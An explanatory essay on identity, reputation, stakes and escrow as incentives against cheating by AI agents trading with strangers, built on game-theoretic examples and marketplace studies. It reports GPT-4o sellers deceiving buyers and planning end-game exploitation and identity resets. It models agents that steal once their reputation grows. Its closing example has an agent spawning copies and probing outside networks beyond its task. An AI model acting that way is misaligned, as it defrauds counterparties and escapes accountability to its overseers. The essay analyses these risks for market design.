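# Identity and reputation as a way to get good behaviour from AI agents that deal with strangers

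## Why agents that meet once may cheat and agents that meet again may not

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, with little human review of each step. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation it represents, and deals with a counterparty, the other side of the transaction. When the counterparty is a stranger it will never meet again, the agent can gain by cheating. One remedy, which medieval merchants used, is to deal only with parties that have a persistent identity and a reputation. A persistent identity is an identifier that stays with the same party across dealings and that the party can't abandon without loss. A reputation is the record of past conduct attached to that identity, as others see it. Several groups now propose using this remedy for AI agents. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), who doubt that it will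 work, describe the idea in *Dissociative Identity* as "Know Your Agent", after the "Know Your Customer" rules that banks follow.

Agents already trade in large numbers. In *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026), Mastercard's head of product, Jorn Lambert, said the sudden popularity of personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots had brought "a bit of a turning point". Mastercard's Agent Pay lets such agents pay shops and settle parking tickets. Many smaller payments run over x402, an open payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase revived. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million agent payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). About 87 percent of payments were for ten cents or less, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

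In an x402 purchase, the agent asks a server for data or a computation, and the server replies with a price, an address and the tokens it accepts. The agent's wallet signs, the payment settles on the blockchain, and the agent gets access. Nobody opens an account and no human approves anything, so neither side needs to know who the other is. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that researchers counted 136.7 million settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, and found that such totals offer little evidence that sellers delivered anything. A buyer can ignore a bad purchase at ten cents a call, but the problem grows with the size of the job.

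There is some evidence that agents can handle both sides of a real market. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on Claude models bargained on behalf of 69 employees over the employees' own belongings and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human stepping in. But the employees were colleagues who later met to hand over the goods. One of them asked for friendly tactics because "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Unlike a stranger on the internet, he had a reputation at the office to protect.

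Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) point out in *The value of reputation on eBay* that buyers in a traditional market can inspect goods before paying, for example by squeezing an orange, and can take some assurance from the seller's premises and local standing. Online, buyers usually pay first and learn the quality afterwards. Buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad ones offer less, so good sellers find the price too low and leave, and the market can shrink. AI agents seem willing to exploit such opportunities. Tewolde reports in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that recent language models consistently defected in single-shot social dilemmas, which are games played once where each player gains by exploiting the other but both end up worse off if both do it.

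### A market in numbers

Suppose some AI agents sell data-cleaning jobs to other AI agents. The buyer pays 60 in advance. Doing the job properly costs the provider 50, so it earns 10. A provider that takes the money and sends back rubbish keeps all 60.

If the buyer and provider never deal again and nobody else hears about it, this is a one-shot interaction, meaning its outcome has no effect on any later dealing. The provider gets 60 by cheating and 10 by being honest, so it cheats. A buyer who foresees this does not buy, and both sides lose a trade that would have benefited them.

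Now suppose that the provider can expect one job per round, and that after a single cheat no buyer ever hires it again. The dealings have become a repeated game, a series in which conduct now can bring reward or punishment later. How much the later rounds weigh depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next round's payoff counts today, including the chance that there is no next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a provider that stays honest earns

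10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100.

A cheat earns 60 once and then nothing, which is 40 less than an honest provider earns. For a general discount factor δ, honesty pays as long as 10 / (1 − δ) is at least 60, so δ must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. At 0.8, honesty is worth only 50, so cheating pays more. If the only reason for discounting is that the provider might drop out of the market after any round, a discount factor of 5/6 corresponds to an expected run of six jobs, including the current one.

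The threat of refusal works only if buyers have reason to carry it out. They do here, because they expect a provider that has cheated to cheat again, so refusing it is their better choice. The argument also requires that nobody knows which job will be the last. If everyone knew that the tenth job was final, the provider would cheat on it. Buyers would foresee this and refuse the tenth job whatever happened on the ninth, so the provider would lose nothing by cheating on the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier job, back to the first.

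Even when the payoffs make honesty stable, it is only one of the stable outcomes. If buyers expect every provider to cheat, they never pay in advance, so providers have no future business to lose. Tewolde describes a theorem that covers both repetition with the same partner and reputation among changing partners. If an outcome is strictly better for every player than a Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone), either mechanism can make that outcome stable, using only threats that players would actually carry out. Tewolde also notes that the existence of such an equilibrium does not mean that a language model will recognise it or play it correctly.

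### Direct and indirect reciprocity

The calculation assumed that no buyer would return to a provider that had cheated, but it left out how the other buyers would find out. In direct reciprocity, a party treats you according to how you treated it, so the cheated buyer goes elsewhere. A standard result is that direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if the probability that the same two parties meet again exceeds c/b, where c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the other side. The provider in the example spends 50 to receive 60, and 50/60 is the 5/6 found above.

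In a market with many thousands of agents, the chance that the same two meet again may be close to zero. Indirect reciprocity, which means treating a party according to how it treated others, does not require repeat meetings. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) showed how it can work. Its simulations repeatedly drew two players at random and let one of them, the donor, decide whether to give up some of its own payoff to help the other. Helping raised the donor's public score by one, and refusing lowered it by one. Each player followed a rule of the form "help anyone whose score is at least k", and rules that earned higher payoffs became more common in the next generation. With 100 players and about 2.5 encounters each per generation, players had almost no chance of meeting the same partner twice. Yet after 166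 generations, every player followed the rule "help anyone whose score is at least zero".

A simpler version of the model gives an exact condition. Let q be the probability that a player knows a partner's record. Nearly all players are discriminators, which help a partner unless they know that it refused to help last time. Each player is a donor half the time and a recipient the other half.

- A discriminator receives b whenever it is a recipient and pays c whenever it is a donor, so it earns (b − c)/2 per round.
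- A lone defector never pays. Once it has refused somebody, it gets help only from players who do not know this, and earns b(1 − q)/2 per round.

The discriminator does better if b − c is greater than b(1 − q), which simplifies to

q > c/b.

The chance q of knowing a partner's record must exceed c/b, the cost of helping divided by its benefit. This is not sufficient, because a defector has a good reputation until it first refuses to help. Nowak and Sigmund therefore also require the average number of rounds to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1, this threshold is about 1.2 rounds when everyone knows everyone's record, 3 when q is 0.2, and 21 when q is 0.11, just above the limit of 0.1.

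Cheating is much harder to deter in the data-cleaning market because margins are thin. Suppose that customers who haven't heard about a provider's cheating keep hiring it. Then even a provider that values the distant future as much as the present does better by cheating every time, unless more than five in six of its later customers know. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises to about 93 percent, because the first cheat always succeeds and its gain counts for more when later income is discounted.

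This becomes harder as groups grow. When Nowak and Sigmund let about ten randomly chosen players watch each encounter, cooperative rules made up 90 percent of the population in groups of 20, 47 percent in groups of 50 and 18 percent in groups of 100. The number of encounters grew with the group, so the drop came from the observers being a smaller share of it. An open market of AI agents is far larger than any of these groups, so it can't rely on word of mouth among those who happened to be watching and needs some way to publish records.

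It also needs a sensible way to judge them. A known defect of the scoring rule in these simulations is that a player who refuses to help a cheat loses a point, just as the cheat did. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists found simple scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once players make mistakes, such as failing to give help they meant to give. Ohtsuki and Iwasa then identified eight norms, the "leading eight", under which cooperation survives such errors. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* defines a norm as an action rule for how to treat others given their reputations, together with an assessment rule for how to update a reputation after each act. In a market of agents, a provider that turns away a known fraudster should therefore not lose standing for it.

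### Informing and deterring

A reputation helps others know what to expect from a party, and it deters misconduct by attaching a penalty to it. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a low rating warns passengers off a driver for the ride-hailing company Uber, and the company may remove the driver if the rating falls below a threshold. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, make much the same distinction between reputations as signals of underlying skill and reputations as motivators for good performance.

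A provider's record can help buyers choose even when the threat of a bad record does not change how the provider behaves. A provider whose software is too poor to clean data properly will not improve under threat, but buyers who can see its record can avoid it. A skilled provider that plans to close next week may have a spotless record, but the threat of losing later business does not deter it from cheating. In the example market every provider can do the job, so the record matters only because it deters cheating. Past honesty is then a good guide to the next job only while the provider still has enough future business to lose.

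### What makes a single dealing part of a longer game

A dealing between strangers counts as one round of a repeated game only if the same party persists from one dealing to the next, somebody sees how it behaved, a record of this reaches its later counterparties, and they act on it.

Friedman and Resnick show that strangers can sustain cooperation if enough of them stay and keep their names. In their model, players meet at random, each sees the other's full history, and a fixed share of players leaves after every period. Two players who cooperate get 1 each. A player who exploits a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. Everyone follows one rule: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and defect against anyone who broke it. Compared with cooperating, a cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period if it is still there. Full cooperation holds as long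 as no more than half the players leave each period, with the chance of staying acting as the discount factor. If players can easily create and drop names ("cheap pseudonyms"), a cheat can return as a newcomer and this rule fails.

It can be hard for an agent to see how another behaved. A public blockchain shows that a payment went through, but not whether the cleaned data was any good. Passing on a record of conduct is also harder if observers disagree about it. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* reports that cooperation thrives in models of indirect reciprocity when reputations are public knowledge. When each party keeps its own private opinions, a justified refusal to cooperate can look like misconduct to someone who thinks well of the party refused. Reputations then decay, and cooperation can collapse.

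When Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who looked only at their own scores and ignored their partners', fewer than 0.1 percent of encounters were cooperative. In their longer simulations, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Players who helped everybody drifted into a population of discriminators, where they did no worse than anyone else. Once they were common enough, defectors returned and exploited them. Similarly, a buyer that hires agents regardless of their records does some harm to other buyers.

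Hu and colleagues list eight preconditions, a longer list, and argue that language-model agents fail to meet them. Operators can change an agent's model, instructions or memory while keeping its name, and can copy or discard the agent at will. One precondition is that the party with the bad record must care about what it loses. A company plainly wants to keep its customers, but whether its software has any equivalent motive depends on how the company built it.

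### What a record was worth on eBay

The auction site eBay is a familiar example of strangers relying on records of past behaviour to trade. After each sale, the buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. Every listing showed the seller's net score, which started at zero and equalled the number of different users who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones.

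Established sellers on eBay may also write better listings and answer questions faster, so a simple comparison of prices is weak evidence of how much buyers value the record itself. Resnick and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the record's effect. One of them, John Swanson, was a postcard dealer with a net score above 2,000 and a single complaint. He opened seven new seller accounts and prepared matched pairs of postcard lots. He listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under a new account, and gave buyers the same service from both. Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more for the lots under his own name, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. He also sold 63 percent of those lots, compared with 56 percent of the lots under the new accounts.

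The evidence is real but not overwhelming, since the result narrowly passes a one-sided significance test (p = 0.044). Some of the premium may also have come from bidders' own experience with Swanson, because past customers who had left him feedback accounted for 24 percent of the bidding on his established account and 11 percent on the new ones.

The researchers then bought from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints on each. In 35 further pairs, they found no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. The sample was small, but they suspected most buyers looked only at the net score, which had barely moved, and never clicked through to the complaints. They cite another study in which the percentage of complaints began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003. If so, a public record that buyers have to look for may do very little to deter cheating.

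A premium of 8.1 percent shows that buyers rewarded a good record. The experiment by Resnick and colleagues does not establish whether the premium was large enough to keep sellers honest, because they did not measure how much a seller could make from one cheat, how many sales it takes to build a strong reputation, or how many cheats that reputation would survive.

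## Checking whether a good name is worth more than one large cheat

Anyone designing a market for AI agents should first compare what a good name is worth with the most an agent could gain by cheating once. Using a typical gain instead will make the market look safer than it is.

The gain from a cheat is whatever it brings in beyond the profit on an honest job. Against this stand the later income that a bad record costs the agent, the expense of starting again under a new name, and any money that the agent forfeits. An agent that expects some of its cheats to go unnoticed will discount these losses accordingly. Honesty pays as long as

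G ≤ p × [δ(V − V′) + K + S].

G is the extra gain from cheating, p is the probability that the cheat is detected, and δ is the discount factor. V is the value of the business from the next round on if the agent keeps its good name, and V′ is that value if the agent carries on after a detected cheat. K is the cost of re-entry, such as an entry fee. S is the stake, which the agent deposits and forfeits if somebody proves misconduct.

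In the data-cleaning market, a provider with a discount factor of 0.9 has a business worth 100. Cheating on a job brings in 60, while doing it honestly brings in 10, so G is 50. The table compares staying honest with cheating on the current job, assuming that every cheat is detected.

| Arrangement | Stay honest | Cheat now |
|---|---|---|
| A cheat can never return | 100 | 60 |
| A cheat returns at once, for free, under a new name | 100 | 60 + 90 = 150 |
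| The same, with a stake of 50 | 100 | 60 + 90 − 50 = 100 |
| A cheat can never return, but has 500 within reach | 100 | 500 |

If the provider can return under a new name immediately and for free, it gains 60 by cheating and then resumes a business with a present value of 90. It would earn even more by cheating every time. A stake of 50 makes cheating and honesty equally profitable, and a larger stake makes honesty more profitable, as long as the provider must post a fresh stake under each new name.

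In the last row, a buyer has given the provider access to an account holding 500 to do an ordinary job. The provider's whole future, including today's profit of 10, is worth 100, so it gains more by taking the 500, even if it is then permanently excluded. The same is true of any amount above 100. A buyer can therefore use this calculation to limit the amount an agent can reach, keeping it below the value of the agent's future business plus its stake.

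That limit can be low. Suppose an agent sells 1,000 ten-cent data calls a day at a profit of two cents each. It makes $20 a day, and with a daily discount factor of 0.99 its business is worth $2,000. After a year it may have a record of 365,000 satisfactory sales, but a client who hands it a $5,000 budget gives it the chance to steal more than its good name is worth.

Cheating is even harder to deter when some of it goes undetected. If only half of all cheats are caught, permanent exclusion costs the data-cleaning provider 45 on average, which is less than the 50 it gains by cheating. Adding a stake of 10 would remove that advantage. If a caught provider can return for free, the stake has to be 100.

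### Prices that pay for honesty

The provider has something to lose only because buyers pay 60 for work that costs 50. Competition would normally push the price down towards 50, and a provider that makes no profit on honest work loses nothing when its customers leave. In the model in Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), a firm that sells at the ordinary competitive price therefore always cheats, even though every customer hears of it by the next period. Customers who understand this pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money", and refuse to buy from anyone who charges less.

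Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives a formula for the lowest price that keeps a seller honest:

p = c + r(c − c₀).

Here p is the price, c is the cost of good work, c₀ is the cost of the worst work that the seller could pass off as good, and r is the interest rate per period. In the data-cleaning market, c is 50 and c₀ is zero. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of one ninth, so the price must be at least 55.56. A buyer should expect bad work from a provider that charges 52.

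Newcomers don't compete these profits away in Shapiro's model, because a newcomer has to build its name at a loss, selling its first job at the price of the worst quality. Here that price is zero, so the newcomer loses 50 on the first job, and the premiums it earns afterwards are worth exactly 50. Klein and Leffler describe another way firms use up the profit, which is to spend it on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a logo, a costly sign or advertising. This spending works like collateral, and it also lets customers who don't know a firm's costs infer that its margin is large enough to be worth protecting.

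Buyers have to pay a larger premium if they are slow to notice cheating. If word of a cheat spreads only after the second bad job, the provider collects 60 from the first job and 54 in present value from the second. The total of 114 is more than the 100 it would earn honestly, so buyers would have to pay about 61.73 per job to keep it honest. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concludes more generally that reputation can work only imperfectly, because it rewards good work only after a delay.

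Klein and Leffler make two assumptions that fit factories better than software. The first is that a firm caught cheating cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. The second is that, before customers find out, a cheating firm can increase its output by less than 1/r times its normal output, where r is the interest rate. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the increase must be less than 20 times normal output. They thought this condition was easy to meet because most producers' costs rise steeply well before output grows that much.

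In the data-cleaning market, 1/r is 9, so no price would be high enough to deter cheating if a cheat could take ten prepaid orders at once where an honest provider handles one. At a price of 60, two orders are enough to make cheating more profitable than honest work, because the cheat collects 120. An agent that does not intend to do the work has no capacity limit, so a marketplace that relies on reputation may also need to cap each provider's open prepaid orders.

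### When a better reputation makes theft more tempting

In the examples so far, the prize is fixed. In practice, clients give more work and more money to agents with better records, so the prize grows with the reputation. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this in *Tempting the Agent*. They have in mind agents that trade on public blockchains, where registries such as ERC-8004 give an agent an identifier and a feedback record but do not tie the agent to a known person or company. Each period in the model runs as follows.

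1. The agent starts with a reputation level F, which is how well customers rate it, and a maturity M, which is how much evidence stands behind the rating. Both lie between 0 and 1.
2. F and M together attract a volume of business, v. Volume rises with both and is zero if either is zero. A good rating attracts more business when a long record supports it.
3. The agent decides whether to continue honestly or to steal. If it continues, it also chooses how much effort to make. It earns a fee f on each unit of volume and pays for its effort and for the money tied up in any stake.
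4. After an honest period, F moves a small step towards the rating that this effort deserves, and M moves a small step towards the agent's current level of activity.
5. If the agent steals, it seizes a share θ of the volume, forfeits its stake and pays a fixed re-entry cost. It then restarts from a penalised state, either under its old name with a bad mark or under a new name with almost no record.

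The agent chooses whatever maximises its discounted income over all future periods. Gatta and colleagues prove that an agent's value never falls when its rating or maturity rises, and in this sense reputation is a form of capital. An agent with a better reputation has more to lose by cheating, which gives it a reason to behave, but it can also steal more, and either effect can be stronger.

The comparison becomes simple when each period barely changes the record, a thief must restart under a new name, and there is no stake. An extra unit of volume adds θ to what the agent can steal today. If the agent stays honest, the same unit brings in f in every period, worth f/(1 − δ) in total. Temptation therefore rises with reputation when

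θ > f/(1 − δ).

In the baseline, the agent can steal 70 percent of the volume or earn a 6 percent fee by acting honestly. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fees are worth 0.60 per unit, less than the 0.70 it could steal, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth 1.20, so a better reputation gives the agent more reason to stay honest.

The formula also shows when theft becomes more profitable than honesty. In the baseline, re-entry costs 0.05, the maximum volume is 1, and a new identity attracts a volume of only 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with a volume of 0.3 can earn 0.18 honestly or about 0.165 by stealing and starting again, so it stays honest. At a volume of 0.8, it can earn 0.48 honestly or about 0.515 by stealing. The switch to theft comes at a volume of about 0.45. A test on small agents alone would therefore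 show reputation working well, but the result would not apply to the larger agents that hold most of the money.

In this limiting case, effort barely affects the rating, so an honest agent has no reason to make any, and "honest" means only that the agent does not steal the money. Gatta and colleagues therefore also solve the full model by computer, on a grid of 300 by 300 combinations of rating and maturity, and measure the share of combinations in which stealing is the better choice. That share generally shrinks as the stake or the discount factor rises. The simple formula is accurate when each period moves the record by a thousandth of the gap, but it diverges from the computed answer as the steps grow to a tenth or a fifth. With faster updating, temptation may rise with reputation in one range and fall in another.

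The computed results also show that stealing is generally optimal in fewer cases when a thief must restart under a new name than when it keeps the old one. The old name keeps most of its value after a theft, so replacing it is the harsher penalty here, even though easily obtained new names are usually the problem. If the rating moves each period by one percent of the gap between it and the latest mark, a theft that earns the lowest possible mark only lowers a rating of 0.90 to 0.891. Averaging one large theft into years of good ratings therefore hardly punishes the thief. A new name is a harsher penalty only because newcomers in the model attract almost no business. If buyers treated newcomers generously, it would be no penalty at all.

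In the model, customers never work out for themselves whether a good name is worth more than one large cheat. This matters even for the direction of the results, which I would otherwise take as a warning, while putting less trust in their size.

The modelled clients keep sending more money to a better-rated agent even after stealing it becomes worthwhile. Real clients might stop before then, which would limit losses but also how large an honest agent could grow. Gatta and colleagues list varied users and data from real agent markets among future extensions.

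### What stakes add and what they cost

A stake can deter theft even by an agent that doesn't care about its future, but the stake then has to be very large. In the baseline of Gatta and colleagues, if tying up one unit of money costs 0.03 per period, an agent that looks only at the current period has to stake about 61 percent of the volume it handles. If the agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and its record changes slowly, their formula implies that about 8 percent is enough, so reputation replaces most of the stake. *AME* (2026), which deals with payments to contributors in generative AI markets, similarly finds that even a low stake removes the incentive to cheat when the expected loss of reputation is large enough.

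The stake must also be larger when cheating is harder to prove. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, studies networks that pay independent hardware owners to provide services such as storage or computing. Software audits the providers, takes part of the stake of any that fail, and puts them on probation at lower pay. For each way of cheating, Qazi divides the gain by the detection gap, which is how much more often a cheating provider fails the audit than an honest one. To deter cheating, the forfeited stake plus the discounted loss of later income must be at least as large as the highest of these ratios. Auditing only one period in ten, instead of every period, makes the required total ten times as large.

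No stake can deter cheating that does not raise the chance of failing the audit. Qazi expects AI computing to be among the hardest cases, because a provider can run a cheaper model than the one the buyer paid for, and an audit of sampled outputs can reveal less when the imitation is better. Data cleaning may have the same problem if buyers can check only a few rows.

Staking money costs honest providers in two ways: they lose the use of the money, and they sometimes forfeit it because of an audit error. Qazi gives an example in which the required deterrent is 20 and no provider can stake more than 10. A provider that stakes the full 10 needs an extra 1.5 per period to make participation worthwhile, 1 for the use of its money and 0.5 for mistaken penalties. The network must also pay providers in good standing about 10.5 more per period than those on probation, to provide the deterrence that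 the stake cannot. In the data-cleaning market, if a stake of 50 cost one percent per round to tie up and was lost to a mistaken ruling once in fifty jobs, an honest provider would lose 1.5 of its profit of 10.

Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues assume that the stake grows with the volume of business, so an agent that attracts more customers must tie up more money. This makes a better rating less valuable to the agent, and they prove that a higher stake never makes an always-honest agent work harder. They advise setting the stake no higher than is needed to deter cheating.

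If tying up a unit of money costs more than 1 − δ each period, a higher stake can make theft relatively more attractive to the largest agents. In the slow-changing case, this never turns an honest agent into a thief as long as that cost stays below the fee. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens at higher costs, when the stake could use up all the profit from honest work.

The two models differ on which providers most need watching. In Qazi's model, providers on probation have the weakest incentive to behave well because they have the least left to lose, whereas in the model of Gatta and colleagues it can be the agents with the best records. The results differ because Qazi leaves out gains from cheating that depend on a provider's own standing. The model of Gatta and colleagues seems to fit better where clients entrust more money to agents with better ratings.

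Some experimental evidence suggests that stakes change what language models do. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played all the buyers and sellers. A seller earned 4 from an honest sale of a high-quality product and 6 from passing off a low-quality product as a high-quality one. In one version, buyers could rely only on ratings. In the other, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with a deposit of 8, and a buyer could challenge the claim for a fee of 1. A seller that lost a challenge ended up with a loss of 2.

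With deposits available, the average number of deceptive sales per run fell from 45.8 to 14.0. Sellers' total profits rose by about a third, because buyers bought more. Under the experiment's payoffs, a seller who deceives with a deposit earns less than an honest one once buyers challenge more than a quarter of such sales. But sellers could also list products without a deposit, and the protection seemed to weaken when Lei and colleagues told sellers that they faced a price war. Deceptive sales then averaged 8.0 with deposits available and 9.8 without, which is not a clear difference given five runs per condition and large variation between runs.

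### Patient providers and fading reputations

All these calculations assume that buyers will buy from providers with good records, but a market can also be stuck with buyers expecting every provider to cheat. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) gives a reason to think that a patient party can escape this. In its model, a long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once but see all earlier play. The opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that this player always takes the action it would most like to commit to.

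For a provider, that could mean always doing good work. Each time it does so when buyers expected otherwise, they become more inclined to believe it always will, and they can be surprised only so many times. Fudenberg and Levine show that as the discount factor approaches 1, the player's payoff in every equilibrium is at least close to what it could get by binding itself to that behaviour. They add that the result needs changing when the two sides do not move at the same time. The data-cleaning market is such a case, because a provider that nobody hires cannot show that it is honest.

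*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that such a reputation does not last if buyers see only a noisy sign of what the provider did. Suppose that 10 percent of jobs done with full effort and 50 percent of jobs done carelessly turn out badly. One bad result then lowers buyers' confidence that a provider is careful from 50 percent to about 17 percent, but from 99.9 percent only to about 99.5 percent. A provider with an excellent name therefore loses almost nothing from a single careless job, so it has an incentive to do some jobs carelessly. As the bad results accumulate, buyers eventually learn what kind of provider it is.

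The two results are compatible because they concern different periods. Fudenberg and Levine study the provider's total payoff from the start as the provider becomes more patient. Cripps and colleagues hold the provider's patience fixed and study the distant future. They also find that a reputation can last forever if buyers see every action perfectly, since any lapse then exposes the provider. This makes objective checks of an agent's work more valuable than a larger number of impressions.

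Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if something keeps renewing customers' doubt about what the provider is like. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) lists later models in which reputations last because long-lived players compete, players' types change over time, or customers have limited memories. A marketplace could imitate limited memory by giving recent jobs more weight, so that providers can't rely on an old record to make up for new carelessness. But this weighting also lets a provider rebuild its reputation sooner after a theft, so large thefts may need to stay on the record longer than ordinary complaints.

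### The last job

When a reputation is worth less than the gain from cheating, buyers may see a spotless record right up to the cheat. A provider that privately knows when it will close does best by working honestly until its last job and then cheating. With two jobs left in the data-cleaning market, cheating at once yields 60, while one honest job followed by a cheat yields 10 + 54 = 64. Gatta and colleagues give the "rug pull", in which cryptocurrency operators attract other people's money and then disappear with it, as an example of the one-time deviation in their model. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), which studies how a seller manages its reputation score, calls the repeated version "build-and-exploit cycles".

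Human sellers show milder signs of the same behaviour. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44 percent before they left the site. Some of those sellers may have left because they were already failing, so they did not necessarily all choose to cheat before leaving. In the simulated market with only ratings, Lei and colleagues questioned the GPT-4o sellers before they acted and classed all of them as planning to exploit the end of the game. About 63 percent also intended to drop a bad name and return under a new one. These were stated plans, and the sellers may not have carried them out.

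Klein and Leffler point out that if customers know that firms eventually close but cannot tell when, a price premium may still keep most sales honest. Buying can then be worthwhile even though some customers will be cheated by a firm in its last period. This is less reassuring when the last job can be thousands of times larger than the usual one.

A stake still deters cheating on the last job if the provider can't withdraw it too soon. Qazi's design keeps the money locked for a set time after a provider asks for it back. In the data-cleaning market, a provider that cheats on its final job and forfeits a stake of 50 keeps 10, the same as it would have earned honestly, so a slightly larger stake makes cheating less profitable than honest work. The lock has to last long enough for the final buyers to inspect the work and complain.

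Another option is to reduce what an agent can gain by cheating. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard under which the client pays into escrow and an evaluator decides whether the provider receives the money or the client gets it back. If the evaluator is competent and honest, a provider that delivers bad work is not paid, even if it is about to leave. Escrow protects only the payment, not the account passwords, customer data or trading budget that a client hands over so that the agent can do the job.

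## Choosing what the identity is attached to

In the calculations so far, a single provider did the work, earned the money and carried the name. With an AI agent, these roles can be split. A company might rent a model from a developer, add its own prompt, tools and stored notes, run hundreds of copies at once, and sell their work through one marketplace account. If one copy cheats a buyer, the marketplace has to decide what to attach the bad mark to.

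| Identity attached to | What its record predicts | Whom a penalty reaches | How somebody could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | How the model tends to behave across all its users | The developer, and every business that uses the model | The operator switches to another model, or copies one whose weights are public |
| The running instance, roughly one session | Whether this session has gone wrong, for example because an attacker has hijacked it | Almost nobody, once the session ends | The user opens a new session |
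| The whole configuration: model, prompt, tools and memory | How well the next job will go, if nothing changes | Whoever built the configuration and earns from it | The operator changes one part, or copies everything under another name |
| The operator's account | How carefully the operator chooses and supervises its agents | The operator, up to what the account is worth | The operator opens another account, or sells or lends this one |
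| The legal owner | Whether somebody will answer for harm | A person or company with assets | The owner forms a new company, or sells the old one |

A reputation informs buyers and deters misconduct, and these purposes favour attaching the identity to different things. A buyer judging how good the next job will be should look at the reputation of the agent's configuration, because changing any part of the configuration can change the work. A penalty has to reach someone who can lose money and who decides how to run the agent, usually the operator or the owner.

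A record attached to the model alone serves neither purpose well. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most AI agents relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A bad mark against one of these models would hurt many sellers who had not cheated anyone.

### What an identifier should carry

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, where an instance covers one user and one history of interaction. One part of the identifier is shared by all instances of the system, and the other is unique to the instance. The identifier carries or links to information that a counterparty could use. They suggest starting with a system card (the developer's account of the system's properties and test results), a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this instance or that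 it created.

Links between sub-agents and the agent that started them help with tracing. In one scenario, an agent starts several sub-agents with different AI companies and has each make scam phone calls. The telephone company logs every sub-agent's identifier, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

Chan and colleagues also suggest what should happen when an instance changes:

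- If a user reloads a saved session, it keeps its identifier, because its earlier incidents still matter.
- If a session splits into two branches, each gets a new identifier linked to their common ancestor.
- If somebody fine-tunes the system, which means training it further, the result gets a new system identifier linked to the old one.
- If the underlying model changes, the system identifier changes too.

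A user can get around the links by pasting the contents of an old session into a new one, so the links work best against people who are not trying to hide.

A counterparty also has to be able to check an identifier. An attacker could alter it in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections, digital signatures and methods of binding an identifier to an agent's outputs can address these attacks, but they don't ensure that the information attached to an identifier is accurate. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its original system card.

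*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking an agent to a legal person. Somebody verifies who the person is, then ties that identity to the agent or its actions. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when a victim needs recourse, much as internet providers can share customer details in a criminal investigation. The paper also proposes certificates, in which an auditor or other party vouches for such things as the tools an agent can use. Somebody must be able to revoke these certificates. They can still mislead, and the paper cites evidence that websites approved by the privacy certifier TRUSTe were less trustworthy than those without its approval.

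Existing proposals differ on how much of the configuration to record. *AICID* (2026), a scheme for AI systems that contribute to scientific work, requires at least an identifier, the agent's name and type, its base model and version, its human operator and its past works. Two agents with the same model and operator could still behave differently because of their prompts, tools or memory, which the minimum entry leaves out. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent's continuity by its identity, memory and executable body, so an agent can move to a new model and still count as the same agent. That suits a user who wants unfinished work to continue, but the rule that a new model means a new system identifier is more useful to a counterparty trying to predict the agent's behaviour.

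### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish between thin and thick identity. Thin identity links an AI's action to a responsible human or organisation. Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself as a distinct, stable unit, so that rewards and penalties reach the system whose goals led to the action.

Their opening example shows why even thin identity can be hard to establish. A householder lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these systems connected through a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection.

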